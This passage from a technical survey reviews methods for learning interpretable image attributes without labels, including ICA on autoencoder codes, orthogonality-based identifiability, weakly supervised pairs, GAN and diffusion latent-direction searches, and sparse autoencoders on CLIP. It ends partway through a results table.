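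Images aren't linear mixtures of their factors, though. With an unrestricted decoder, stretching, rotating and unstretching the square can map it onto itself while mixing diameter with raggedness. But this stretches some parts of the square and squeezes others, so a decoder that has to roughly preserve distances allows much less of this mixing.

### Consistent codes and correct codes

Nelson and colleagues turn this idea into a practical method. They call a representation *statistically identifiable* if retraining the model reproduces it, up to a small error $\epsilon$ and a simple change such as a rotation. They call it *structurally identifiable* if it also matches the factors that generated the data.

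Their first theorem is about consistency. It assumes that every fully trained run gives the same outputs, which for an autoencoder means the same reconstructions. It also assumes that the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$. The codes from any two runs then match after a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

$$\epsilon = c\,\Delta\,\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

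where $c$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the model. The square root is about 0.46 at $L = 0.1$ and 0.14 at $L = 0.01$, so cutting the distortion tenfold shrinks the bound only about threefold.

The second theorem deals with the leftover rotation. *Whitening* makes the code's dimensions uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. ICA then looks for the rotation that makes them as independent as possible. After both steps, the runs match up to the order and signs of their dimensions, again with a small error.

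To get from consistency to correctness, the third theorem also requires that the true factors be independent and non-Gaussian, that the reconstruction be perfect, and that the real process that turns factors into images roughly preserve distances. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a white square sliding across a black background, where each step changes the same number of pixels. Varying the square's size complicates this, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one. The theorem can still apply if the range of sizes is limited, but with a larger error. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions on distance are hard to test.

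The resulting recipe is simple: train an ordinary autoencoder with weight decay, whiten its codes and apply ICA. These are the averages over four image datasets:

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

ICA clearly improves the plain autoencoder. Its lead over β-VAE is less convincing because nearly all of it comes from Shapes3D, where ICA's modularity was 0.79 and β-VAE's was 0.59. On MPI3D, the only dataset of real photographs, ICA scored 0.44 and β-VAE 0.45. The comparison also omits Hsu and colleagues' latent quantization, which averaged 0.76 under the same protocol.

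Because compactness is low, a doctor reading a lesion classifier might have to add up the contributions of several dimensions that could all be called "colour".

Training used no labels, but Nelson and colleagues chose the amount of weight decay by scoring models against the true factors, as Hsu and colleagues had done. The results are therefore not fully unsupervised, and the table shows the best case for each method.

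They also measured consistency in models that other teams had trained more than once. For one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, ICA removed 59% of the disagreement that the best possible rotation could remove. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, it removed 25%.

The most realistic test used microscope images of cells. Some of the variation in these images is biological, and some comes from the plate that held the cells. Nelson and colleagues took codes from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder, and trained classifiers to distinguish genetically altered cells from controls. They tested the classifiers on plates not used in training, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the gene MTOR, the raw codes scored 0.663, whitened codes 0.690 and codes with ICA 0.705. Replacing ICA with a random rotation gave 0.679.

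The random rotation is a useful control because it doesn't change the information in a code. The classifiers were decision trees, which split on one dimension at a time, so they benefit when a dimension lines up with something relevant. ICA gave the best score for all six genes, but never by more than 0.025 over whitening alone. The true factors in these images are unknown, so the result can't show whether individual dimensions match biological attributes that a person could name.

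### Factors with orthogonal effects

Simon and colleagues drop the requirement that factors be independent. Their result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although they present it as a challenge. The theorem only rules out success without added assumptions, and they make strong ones.

Let the vector $a$ be the change in every pixel when diameter increases slightly, and let $b$ be the same for raggedness. Their main assumption is that $a \cdot b = 0$ at every image. In the rotated code, the two corresponding vectors are $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, and their product is

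$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2\big).$$

This is zero only if both factors change the image equally strongly. Orthogonality therefore excludes the rotated code in most cases, and excluding it in the rest requires a further assumption. When the factors are independent, it is enough to assume that at most one is normally distributed. When they are dependent, Simon and colleagues assume that each factor has a limited range and that every combination of values is possible. After rescaling, the possible codes then fill a box.

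The proof for dependent factors compares two models that both fit the data and satisfy the assumptions. The map from one code to the other must send the box to itself, so faces go to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. Moving along an edge therefore changes only one factor in each code. A further condition extends this result from a corner to the interior. Roughly, it requires that varying several factors together reveals nothing that varying them one at a time wouldn't.

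Orthogonality is more plausible for some pairs of lesion attributes than for others. Darkening a lesion changes its interior and widening it changes its edge, so these two effects barely overlap. But widening a lesion and roughening its border both change the edge. Those effects are orthogonal, meaning their product is zero, only if the rough border moves inwards as much as outwards. If what doctors call raggedness is mostly outward growth, the method would have to find some other attribute. Simon and colleagues say that orthogonality should serve as a definition of a meaningful factor, not as a property to verify in a dataset. Their guarantee therefore covers attributes that meet the definition, which may not be the ones that practitioners use.

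The other conditions are also demanding. A corner of the box is a lesion that is extreme on every factor at once, and a real dataset may not contain one. The condition that extends the proof inwards involves derivatives of every order, which seems very hard to check on photographs.

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that model a distribution exactly, on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Without a penalty for non-orthogonal effects, the flows fitted the data just as well but failed to recover the factors. With the penalty, recovery was often nearly perfect, and about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones. The data were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the results support the mathematics but don't show whether the same holds for photographs. The researchers say that enforcing orthogonality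 efficiently on high-dimensional data remains an unsolved problem.

In an image experiment that bears more directly on VAEs, Simon and colleagues replaced the separate Gaussian noise on each dimension of a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution. The average DCI disentanglement score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.18, although the ordinary β-VAE's scores varied widely across its ten seeds. This supports Rolínek's explanation that VAEs separate factors largely because of how they add noise.

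### Pairs of images and a few labels

In the two-factor example, only the angle of rotation is unknown, and a handful of lesions with measured diameters would be enough to estimate it. Real codes have more dimensions and more complicated distortions, but a small amount of extra information can still help a lot.

Pairs of images can supply this information in place of labels. Suppose two photographs show lesions that differ in diameter but are equally ragged. The photographs differ in only one dimension of the correct code but in both dimensions of the rotated code. A model that has to account for such pairs by changing a single dimension can't use the rotated code.

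Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. If the factors are independent and one knows how many of them differ within each pair, though not necessarily which ones, every model that matches the distribution of pairs is disentangled. The result also requires pairs varied enough to isolate each factor. If diameter and raggedness always change together or stay fixed together, no number of pairs can separate them.

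Since the number of changed factors is usually unknown, their Ada-GVAE method estimates it for each pair. It measures how much the encoder's output differs between the two images on each dimension, sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest differences, and gives both images the same value on every dimension below the threshold. If the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 5.1, the threshold is 2.6 and only the last dimension may change. In a study of more than 15,000 models on five datasets, Locatello and colleagues found that pairs were enough to learn disentangled codes reliably and to select good models without factor labels.

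Repeat photographs of a lesion could supply such pairs. Two photographs taken on the same day would help separate lighting and camera angle from the lesion itself. Separating its diameter from its raggedness would require photographs from follow-up visits at which only one of the two had changed.

People can also provide comparisons, such as which of two lesions is wider. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analyse when such comparisons, matched pairs, or labels for some of the factors guarantee disentanglement.

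### When factors are correlated

If the factors behind the data are independent, the correct code fits as well as its rotated versions, but if the factors are correlated, it can fit worse than a code that mixes them. For example, older people tend to have greyer hair, so a model with separate, independent dimensions for age and greyness would generate too many grey-haired teenagers. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that a model that treats its dimensions as independent can match the data exactly only by mixing the correlated factors.

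Their experiments covered 4,260 models. When they strongly correlated an object's size with the viewing angle in Shapes3D, a measure of how entangled the two were rose from 0.08 to 0.38. The effect was smaller on two other datasets (0.11 to 0.17 and 0.16 to 0.20). Typically, one dimension followed the joint trend and another followed deviations from it. For age and hair, that would mean one dimension for "older and greyer" and another for "grey for their age". The standard disentanglement scores didn't reveal the problem, and neither did reconstruction, because a model with mixed dimensions could still rebuild combinations that never appeared in training.

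The ICA recipe has the same difficulty. Suppose age and greyness have a correlation of 0.8. Whitening along the main trend gives one dimension that correlates 0.95 with both, and another that correlates 0.32 with age and −0.32 with greyness. ICA can rotate these dimensions, but they stay uncorrelated, so they can't equal two correlated factors. Nelson and colleagues' consistency theorems don't require independent factors, so many runs with different seeds could agree closely on the same mixed dimensions, and their agreement would be misleading.

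Modelling the causal relations between factors explicitly does not guarantee that unlabelled data will identify those factors. In *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025) assume that each factor is a function of its causes plus independent noise. If greyness equals $h(\text{age})$ plus noise, a code consisting of age and $\text{greyness} - h(\text{age})$ has two independent dimensions and fits the images equally well. Ong and colleagues prove that such alternative codes exist in general, although their method tended to recover the real structure in experiments.

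It isn't obvious that age and greyness should count as separate factors. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use a causal definition under which factors may be correlated through a common cause, as long as directly changing one doesn't change the others. Age and greyness don't meet this definition because ageing turns hair grey, even though dyeing hair doesn't change a person's age. Orthogonality requires that their effects not overlap, so "age" would have to mean everything about ageing except greying. The requirement that all combinations be possible is easier to meet, since some young people have grey hair, but Simon and colleagues note that a finite dataset may not include every possible combination.

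Training on paired images can disentangle correlated factors, even though the theorem behind the method assumes that factors are independent. When Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs from correlated data, the models often reached perfect disentanglement scores. The two images in each pair differed in exactly one factor. Photographs of a person before and after a haircut might meet that condition, but photographs taken ten years apart wouldn't.

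A few labels also help. Träuble and colleagues took models that had mixed size with viewing angle, found the two dimensions responsible, and fitted a linear regression from those dimensions to the true values. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement measure fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. The linear repair fails when the mixing involves more than two dimensions or when a factor, such as colour category, has no natural order.

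*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no code can store correlated factors in independent parts, even with complete labels, so it proposes conditional independence as the target instead. Roughly, this means the scores for age and greyness may be correlated across the dataset, but once the true greyness is known, the greyness score should carry no further information about the age score.

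## Finding attribute directions in a trained image generator

One can search the latent space of an existing image generator for directions that each change a single attribute, without training a new model. The rotation argument applies here too, because the generator's images don't show which axes are the right ones. Each search method therefore needs a rule for preferring some directions over others, and that rule affects which attributes the method finds.

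Researchers developed most of these methods for *generative adversarial networks* (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a vector of random numbers, $z$, into an image, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The numbers in $z$ usually come from a standard normal distribution. Moving $z$ in a random direction tends to change several properties of the image at once.

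### Directions with the largest effects

StyleGAN, a widely used GAN, first converts $z$ into another vector, $w$, and feeds $w$ to every layer of the generator. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) look for the directions in which $w$ varies most. They generate a million values of $w$ and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. They run a traversal along each of these directions, called components, to see what it does.

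In a face generator, the first 100 of the 512 components account for 85% of the variance. The first component mostly changes apparent gender, but the second changes both gender and head rotation. Härkönen and colleagues rotate the head with less change in gender by changing $w$ only where it enters the first three layers. This is more useful for editing than for scoring, because a generated image normally has the same $w$ at every layer, so its score on the second component still reflects both attributes.

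The components are also nearly independent. Any two share at most 0.3 bits of information, while each has an entropy of about 7 to 9 bits. But as with the rotated lesion code, an independent component can still mix two attributes.

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, avoid sampling altogether. Their method, SeFa, examines the generator's first step, which computes $y = Az + b$ from the latent vector. Moving $z$ by $\alpha n$ changes $y$ by $\alpha A n$, whatever the starting image. SeFa therefore looks for the unit-length directions that maximise

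$$\lVert A n \rVert^2.$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^{\top}A$ with the largest eigenvalues, and computing them takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that this is approximately PCA on the generator's weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to the generator's codes or activations.

Both methods favour attributes with large effects inside the generator. Shen and Zhou found no direction for glasses in a generator of celebrity faces, which they attribute to glasses not being a large enough variation. Both methods could therefore miss a lesion's ragged border, as could a VAE with a large $\beta$.

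In a test on 2,000 images, SeFa's gender direction raised a separate attribute predictor's gender score by 0.55, but it also raised the age score by 0.46. The gender direction from InterFaceGAN, an earlier method that uses labelled attributes, did better, with changes of 0.59 and 0.20. But InterFaceGAN's glasses direction changed the gender score (0.37) more than the glasses score (0.24).

In a user study, ten annotators examined the 50 strongest SeFa directions from each group of layers in five generators. For the last layers of a car generator, the paper reports 22 directions with an obvious effect and 34 that were meaningful. It is odd for more directions to be meaningful than to have an obvious effect, and this happens throughout the results, so the two labels may be swapped.

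### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, learn a set of directions whose effects are easy to distinguish. The directions are the columns of a matrix $A$, and the generator itself stays fixed. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random code $z$, a direction number $k$ and a distance $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6.
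2. Generate one image from $z$ and another from $z + \varepsilon a_k$, where $a_k$ is column $k$ of $A$.
3. Show both images to a second network, the *reconstructor*, which outputs a guess $\hat{k}$ at the direction and a guess $\hat{\varepsilon}$ at the distance.
4. Adjust both the reconstructor and the directions to make the guesses more accurate.

The objective is

$$\min_{A,R}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[L_{cl}(k,\hat{k}) + \lambda L_r(\varepsilon,\hat{\varepsilon})\big],$$

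where $R$ is the reconstructor, $L_{cl}$ is the cross-entropy error on the direction, $L_r$ is the absolute error on the distance, and $\lambda = 0.25$.

Two directions that both mainly zoom in are hard to tell apart, so training pushes them towards different effects. On handwritten digits, one direction initially changed both the digit and its stroke thickness, but by the end of training it changed only the thickness.

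The distance term prevents a direction from turning every starting image into the same picture, which would make the direction easy to recognise but erase any sign of how far the code moved. Voynov and Babenko also keep the columns at unit length, because very long columns cause the same collapse.

But distinct directions can still combine several attributes. In the rotated lesion code, the reconstructor could easily distinguish the "wide and ragged" direction from the "wide and smooth" one by the border, so the objective would not separate width from raggedness.

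The results suggest that this matters in practice. Eleven assessors, all with a background in machine learning or computer vision, judged whether each direction consistently affected a single, easily interpreted property.

| Images | Random directions: identified by network | Random directions: judged interpretable | Learned directions: identified by network | Learned directions: judged interpretable |
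|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46% | 6% | 88% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 85% | 0% | 99% | 26% |
| Celebrity faces | 60% | 29% | 90% | 30% |
| ImageNet objects | 76% | 19% | 85% | 69% |

On anime faces, a reconstructor could identify random directions 85% of the time, yet the assessors found none of them interpretable. On celebrity faces, learning the directions made them much easier to identify but hardly more interpretable. The ImageNet result looks better, but the assessors also judged 66% of that generator's original coordinate axes interpretable, and those required no search. The search still found directions for some attributes that few people would have thought to label, such as how faded the background is.

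Using more directions also raised the share that the assessors approved, from 30% with 15 directions on ImageNet to 69% with 120. The directions in a small set are easy to tell apart even when each one mixes several properties, so training does less to separate those properties. However, a large set often contains duplicates.

Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, applied the same search to 246,016 chest CT slices. They used both a GAN and a VAE and consistently found eight attributes: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position, thickness, breast size and the slice's position along the body. These mostly describe the patient's build and position, and none is a sign of disease. Schön, who had no formal training in reading medical images, named the directions, and the paper acknowledges that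 an expert might have found more.

Contrastive methods apply a similar idea to the generator's internal activations. For each direction, Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, measure how a move along it changes the activations for several starting images. If $f_i^k$ is the change that direction $k$ causes for image $i$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \sum_{l \neq k} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^l)/\tau\big)},$$

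where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when a direction has a similar effect on every image and a different effect from the other directions. The direction can also depend on the starting code, so the step that adds a smile to one face needn't be the same vector as the step for another face.

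Yüksel and colleagues report that 100 online participants found about 80% of the 32 directions meaningful. This figure includes every answer except "no". Participants gave a definite "yes" for 14.4 directions on average, or 45%.

### Directions in diffusion models

Diffusion models are harder to search because they produce an image over many denoising steps, so no single vector plays the role of $w$. If the sampling method adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the image. But this noise is as large as the image and isn't organised by meaning, so editing it directly can distort the image.

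Mingi Kwon and colleagues proposed an alternative called *h-space*. At each step, the denoising network compresses the noisy image to a small set of activations before expanding it again. The h-space code consists of these activations from all the steps. Adding the same vector to them changes different images in similar ways, and scaling the vector up strengthens the change.

This code is incomplete, however. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) swapped the h-space activations of two generated faces while keeping the noise the same. This transferred high-level properties such as gender, but not the background. A classifier that uses only h-space could miss fine details because the network's skip connections bypass h-space.

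Haas and colleagues first searched h-space without labels, using PCA at each denoising step. On faces, this produced directions for pose, gender, age and smiling, but it missed most local changes, such as closing the eyes. To find local changes, they used the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the network's output responds to small changes in the innermost activations. For a single image, they computed the directions that change the output most. Some of these directions opened the eyes or raised the eyebrows, and they had similar effects on other faces. The PCA directions were less interpretable for models trained on churches or bedrooms, where the images are less neatly aligned than portraits.

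They also tried using existing attribute classifiers to find directions. They generated many faces, selected those with the highest and lowest scores for an attribute, and used the average difference between the two groups' codes as the attribute's direction. This method lets a user choose the attribute, but someone must already have labelled examples of it to train the classifier.

The glasses direction again had large side effects. Haas and colleagues measured them with CLIP, a model that scores how well a description fits an image. Moving along the direction changed the score for glasses by 0.32, but those for age by 0.68 and gender by 0.66. To remove an unwanted attribute with direction $v_2$ from a direction $v_1$, they subtracted the part of $v_1$ that points along $v_2$:

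$$v_{1 \perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_2 \rVert^2}\, v_2.$$

After this correction, the glasses edit changed age by 0.13, gender by 0.07 and glasses by 0.38. Its effect on the score for hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, nearly as large as its effect on glasses. The correction also requires directions for the unwanted attributes, which someone working without labels may not have.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, adapted Voynov and Babenko's search to h-space. Limiting the length of each move wasn't enough to keep the images realistic, because the normal range of h-space codes is unknown. In early attempts, every digit turned into the same meaningless pattern. They solved this by adding a discriminator that penalises unrealistic images. On celebrity faces, the reconstructor identified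 93% of moves, but human assessors accepted only 28% of the directions, close to the 30% for the GAN version.

More recent work looks for the variations that a text-to-image model can produce from one prompt. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues apply PCA to CLIP's representations of the generated images. The results depend on what CLIP represents, which may differ from what the generator can control. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the generator's gradients instead. Suppose a model produces both Christmas elves and armoured warriors from the prompt "a picture of an elf". The method takes two of these images, adds noise to the first, and has the model estimate the clean picture. It then calculates how to change the vector for the word "elf" to bring that estimate closer to the second image.

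The result is a gradient,

$$g = 2J^{\top}(\hat{x} - x'),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the model's estimate, $x'$ is the second image and $J$ describes how the estimate responds to the word's vector. Multiplying by $J^{\top}$ removes any difference between the images that the word can't control. Skierś and colleagues collect 10,000 such gradients and decompose them with PCA or a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary.

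On synthetic squares, triangles and circles with three, four and six varying attributes, the method recovered nearly all of the space that those attributes span, with a recall of at least 0.94 for each shape. Precision was about 0.95 for squares and triangles but 0.73 for circles, where the recovered space included some directions that matched no attribute. Any rotation of the directions within that space would get the same scores, so the test doesn't show that each direction tracks one attribute.

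A classifier that uses these directions would also need a separate way to score images. Every image generated from a prompt shares the same word vector, so the vector doesn't indicate how much of an attribute a particular image has.

Most of these methods also rely on people to interpret the directions. *SCALEX* (2025) notes that PCA and Jacobian methods need someone to inspect each direction and decide what it means, which is slow for hundreds of directions, although language models can now help name them.

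### Searches steered by a classifier

Another way to choose directions is to keep those that change an existing classifier's output. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduces StylEx, a method that does this. StylEx is meant to explain the existing classifier, but its search could also supply attributes for a new one.

StylEx trains a StyleGAN together with an encoder. The generator receives the encoder's code for a real image and the classifier's output for that image, and is trained to rebuild the image. Training also penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt images, which encourages the generator to preserve details the classifier uses.

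The search then examines *style coordinates*, the individual numbers that control each layer of the generator:

1. For images that the classifier doesn't assign to a chosen class, move each coordinate up and down and record the change in the score for that class.
2. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
3. Set aside the images for which this one change had a large effect.
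4. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or there are enough attributes.

Lang and colleagues tested whether changing up to ten of the selected coordinates could reverse the classifier's decision on 1,000 images. They compared StylEx with the same search on a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Decisions reversed, generator trained without classifier | Decisions reversed, StylEx |
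|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Including the classifier made little difference for faces but a large one for leaves and retinas, where the signs of disease are small. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that reversing 94% of decisions took 40 coordinates. A classifier built on that many attributes would be hard to interpret.

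StylEx also has better evidence from users than most of these methods. In one test, people saw two animations of an attribute, then chose which of two others showed the same attribute. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, a different group described each change in one to four words. For all but one coordinate, all the descriptions shared a word. Everyone wrote "glasses" for the coordinate with the largest effect on perceived age. This second test covered only faces, cats and dogs, so it doesn't show that clinicians would agree on the names of retinal attributes.

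Reusing these coordinates as inputs to a new classifier could cause leakage. The generator computes them partly from the old classifier's output, so a coordinate named "glasses" could also encode some of the old classifier's age prediction. A linear head could then predict age well from that coordinate by using the leaked prediction rather than the presence of glasses.

*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design with a diffusion model. It encodes each image with an encoder and attaches the classifier's output to the resulting code. Contrastive training then finds distinct directions in the combined code, and a ranking step like the one in StylEx keeps those that change the classifier's output most.

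Bourou and colleagues applied DiffEx to microscope images of cells before and after drug treatment. For breast cancer cells treated with a toxic compound, one direction removed the cytoplasm and most of the nuclei, another removed most of the cytoplasm but not all the nuclei, and a third moved the nuclei closer together. These changes match visible effects of the drug. In a second dataset, the drug scatters a cell structure called the Golgi apparatus, and every direction DiffEx found reproduced this change. They suggest that there may be little else to find in the images, which have only two colour channels.

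The paper compares DiffEx with GCD, an earlier method that searches a similar space using a single image. On faces, GCD changed several attributes at once, while DiffEx mostly shortened the hair. On the cell images, GCD found no usable explanation. Nobody tested whether biologists could recognise the attributes. The paper also measures the Golgi apparatus separately, but it reports the result inconsistently. The Golgi covers a larger area in untreated cells according to the text, but a smaller one according to a figure caption. The caption fits the drug's known effect better.

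### Mixed and missing attributes

A direction can mix attributes because of a flaw in the search or because the generator learned the attributes together. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car look sportier also placed it on an open road, while a more family-oriented car appeared in woods or on city streets. They suspect this reflects the backgrounds in marketing photographs. A car classifier that used a "sporty" score might therefore rely partly on the road in the image.

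A direction can also have different effects on different images. Their wrinkle direction aged adult faces but barely changed children's, and their makeup direction had little effect on male faces. The generator had apparently not learned to produce children with wrinkles or men with makeup. Even traversals from many starting images would miss both problems if the images all showed adult women.

Rare attributes may be missing from a generator's images. When Lang and colleagues trained the retina generator without the classifier, it produced only healthy-looking eyes, so the search had no disease attributes to find. Someone looking only at the generated images might not notice, since each could be a convincing picture of a healthy retina. Training with a disease classifier fixed the problem, but that classifier needed disease labels.

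Data preparation can also remove attributes. Härkönen and colleagues found no direction that moved a face sideways, because the training photographs were all centred. Losing face position is convenient, but cropping every lesion to the same width would likewise make diameter difficult to recover.

### Scoring a real image

To classify a real photograph, we first need its latent code. A VAE's encoder provides this, but an ordinary GAN can only turn codes into images. *GAN inversion* finds a code for the photograph, either by adjusting a code until the generated image resembles the photograph or by training a separate encoder to predict the code. Shen and Zhou used inversion to remove glasses from real portraits and change their pose. They showed successful examples but didn't measure how often the inverted code preserves each attribute.

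Once an image has a code, its score on an attribute can be its position along the corresponding direction. For a code $w$, an average code $\mu$ and a unit-length direction $v_k$, this is

$$s_k = v_k \cdot (w - \mu).$$

The formula works well for GANSpace and SeFa because their directions are at right angles, but Voynov and Babenko's directions may not be. If the directions for width and raggedness are 60 degrees apart, moving a lesion's code one unit along the width direction also raises its raggedness score by 0.5. Finding the combination of directions that best reproduces the code corrects for this, as long as there are no more directions than latent dimensions. Schön and colleagues got their clearest directions by learning 100 of them in a 32-dimensional space. An image then has no unique set of 100 scores, and many different sets of weights in a linear head would produce identical predictions.

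The directions that LatentCLR and DiffEx find can depend on the starting image, so there may be no fixed axis along which to measure two lesions, even if each edit looks sensible.

Inversion can also fail without any obvious sign. If the generator can't produce a ragged border, a ragged lesion may get the scores of a smooth one. Comparing the photograph with its reconstruction should reveal this for a GAN, as it does for a VAE.

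That comparison is less informative with diffusion models. Zhang and colleagues encode a real face by running sampling in reverse to find the noise that would regenerate it. DiffEx also uses recovered noise alongside its code, and its reconstructions are very close to the originals. For the Golgi images, the classifier still labels 95% of the reconstructions correctly. But the noise can carry details that the code leaves out, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the attribute scores contain everything of interest. A stricter check would be to keep the code and replace the noise. If a lesion's border then changes from ragged to smooth, the code didn't record the border properly.

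## Extracting attributes with sparse autoencoders

The direction searches above mostly start from an image generator. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can extract attributes from almost any trained network, including one that isn't a generator. It works on the network's activations, which are the numbers a layer computes for an input.

Language models and diffusion models generate text and images, whereas CLIP and DINO turn an image into a vector that other systems use for tasks such as search or classification. DINO learned from images alone, but CLIP learned from images paired with captions, which often mention attributes. So "without labels" describes CLIP more loosely than it does the lesion networks. Nobody labelled CLIP's images with a fixed list of attributes, but its captions contained much of the vocabulary for them.

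### The dictionary and the sparsity penalty

An SAE rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of vectors from a learned list, the *dictionary*. An encoder computes the weights and a decoder adds up the vectors:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the dictionary has a fixed vector $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$ that depends on the input, and is active when $f_i$ is above zero. The dictionary usually has several times more entries than $x$ has numbers. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) states the two assumptions behind this design, which are that activations are sums of fixed vectors and that a network uses more of these vectors than it has dimensions.

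With so many entries, an SAE could reconstruct $x$ in countless ways. Training therefore adds a penalty on the total strength:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The penalty switches most entries off, but it also weakens the ones that stay on. Suppose a single entry with a vector of length 1 would fit the input best at strength $a$. Minimising $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a - \lambda/2$ is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, an ideal strength of 3 becomes 2.5 and an ideal strength of 0.4 becomes 0. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that this can hide subtle but important attributes, much as a large $\beta$ can in a VAE.

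The main alternative, TopK, drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage but gives an image of a blank wall as many active entries as one of a crowded street. A variant, BatchTopK, keeps an average of $k$ entries per input across a batch, so complicated inputs can use more than simple ones. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs.

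Sparsity also partly helps with the rotation problem. Suppose "striped" and "pink" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and an image is striped but not pink. The correct dictionary, with one entry per attribute, describes the image using a single entry at strength 1. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two entries at 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the correct dictionary. But if the image is both striped and pink, the total is 2 for the correct dictionary and only 1.41 for the rotated one, because one of the rotated vectors points directly at "striped and pink".

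Sparsity works best for attributes that most inputs lack and that don't usually appear together. Lesion diameter is a poor fit because every lesion has one. An SAE might well learn separate entries for small and large lesions instead of a single scale.

An SAE's code has thousands of dimensions, most of them zero for any given input, whereas the lesion VAEs had ten, and every one that hadn't collapsed varied from image to image. The SAE's objective also doesn't encourage dimensions to be independent, so "beard" and "man" can have separate dimensions even though they are correlated.

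An SAE trained on CLIP reconstructs CLIP's vector, not the photograph, so researchers can't vary an entry and watch the picture change. They usually look at the images that activate the entry most strongly instead.

### Discover-then-Name

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built a complete concept bottleneck this way. Their main example uses a version of CLIP that turns each image into 1,024 numbers:

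1. They trained an SAE with 8,192 entries on CLIP's vectors for CC3M, a collection of about three million web images. The SAE never saw the captions.
2. They passed the 20,000 most frequent English words through CLIP's text encoder and gave each entry the word whose vector pointed most nearly in the same direction as its own.
3. They froze the SAE and trained a linear head on its strengths, with a penalty that pushes most of the head's weights towards zero.

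A new classification task requires repeating only the last step. The first step depended partly on labels, because Rao and colleagues chose the SAE's settings by how well CLIP could still classify ImageNet photographs from the reconstructed vectors.

They compared the resulting classifiers with an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's raw vectors and with earlier bottlenecks that start from a list of attributes, including Label-free CBM and CDM. ImageNet has 1,000 kinds of object, Places365 has 365 kinds of scene, and the two CIFAR datasets contain small images of 10 and 100 kinds of object. These are the accuracies with a larger CLIP model, ViT-B/16:

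| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on raw CLIP vectors | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.4% | 50.6% | 94.6% | 77.4% |
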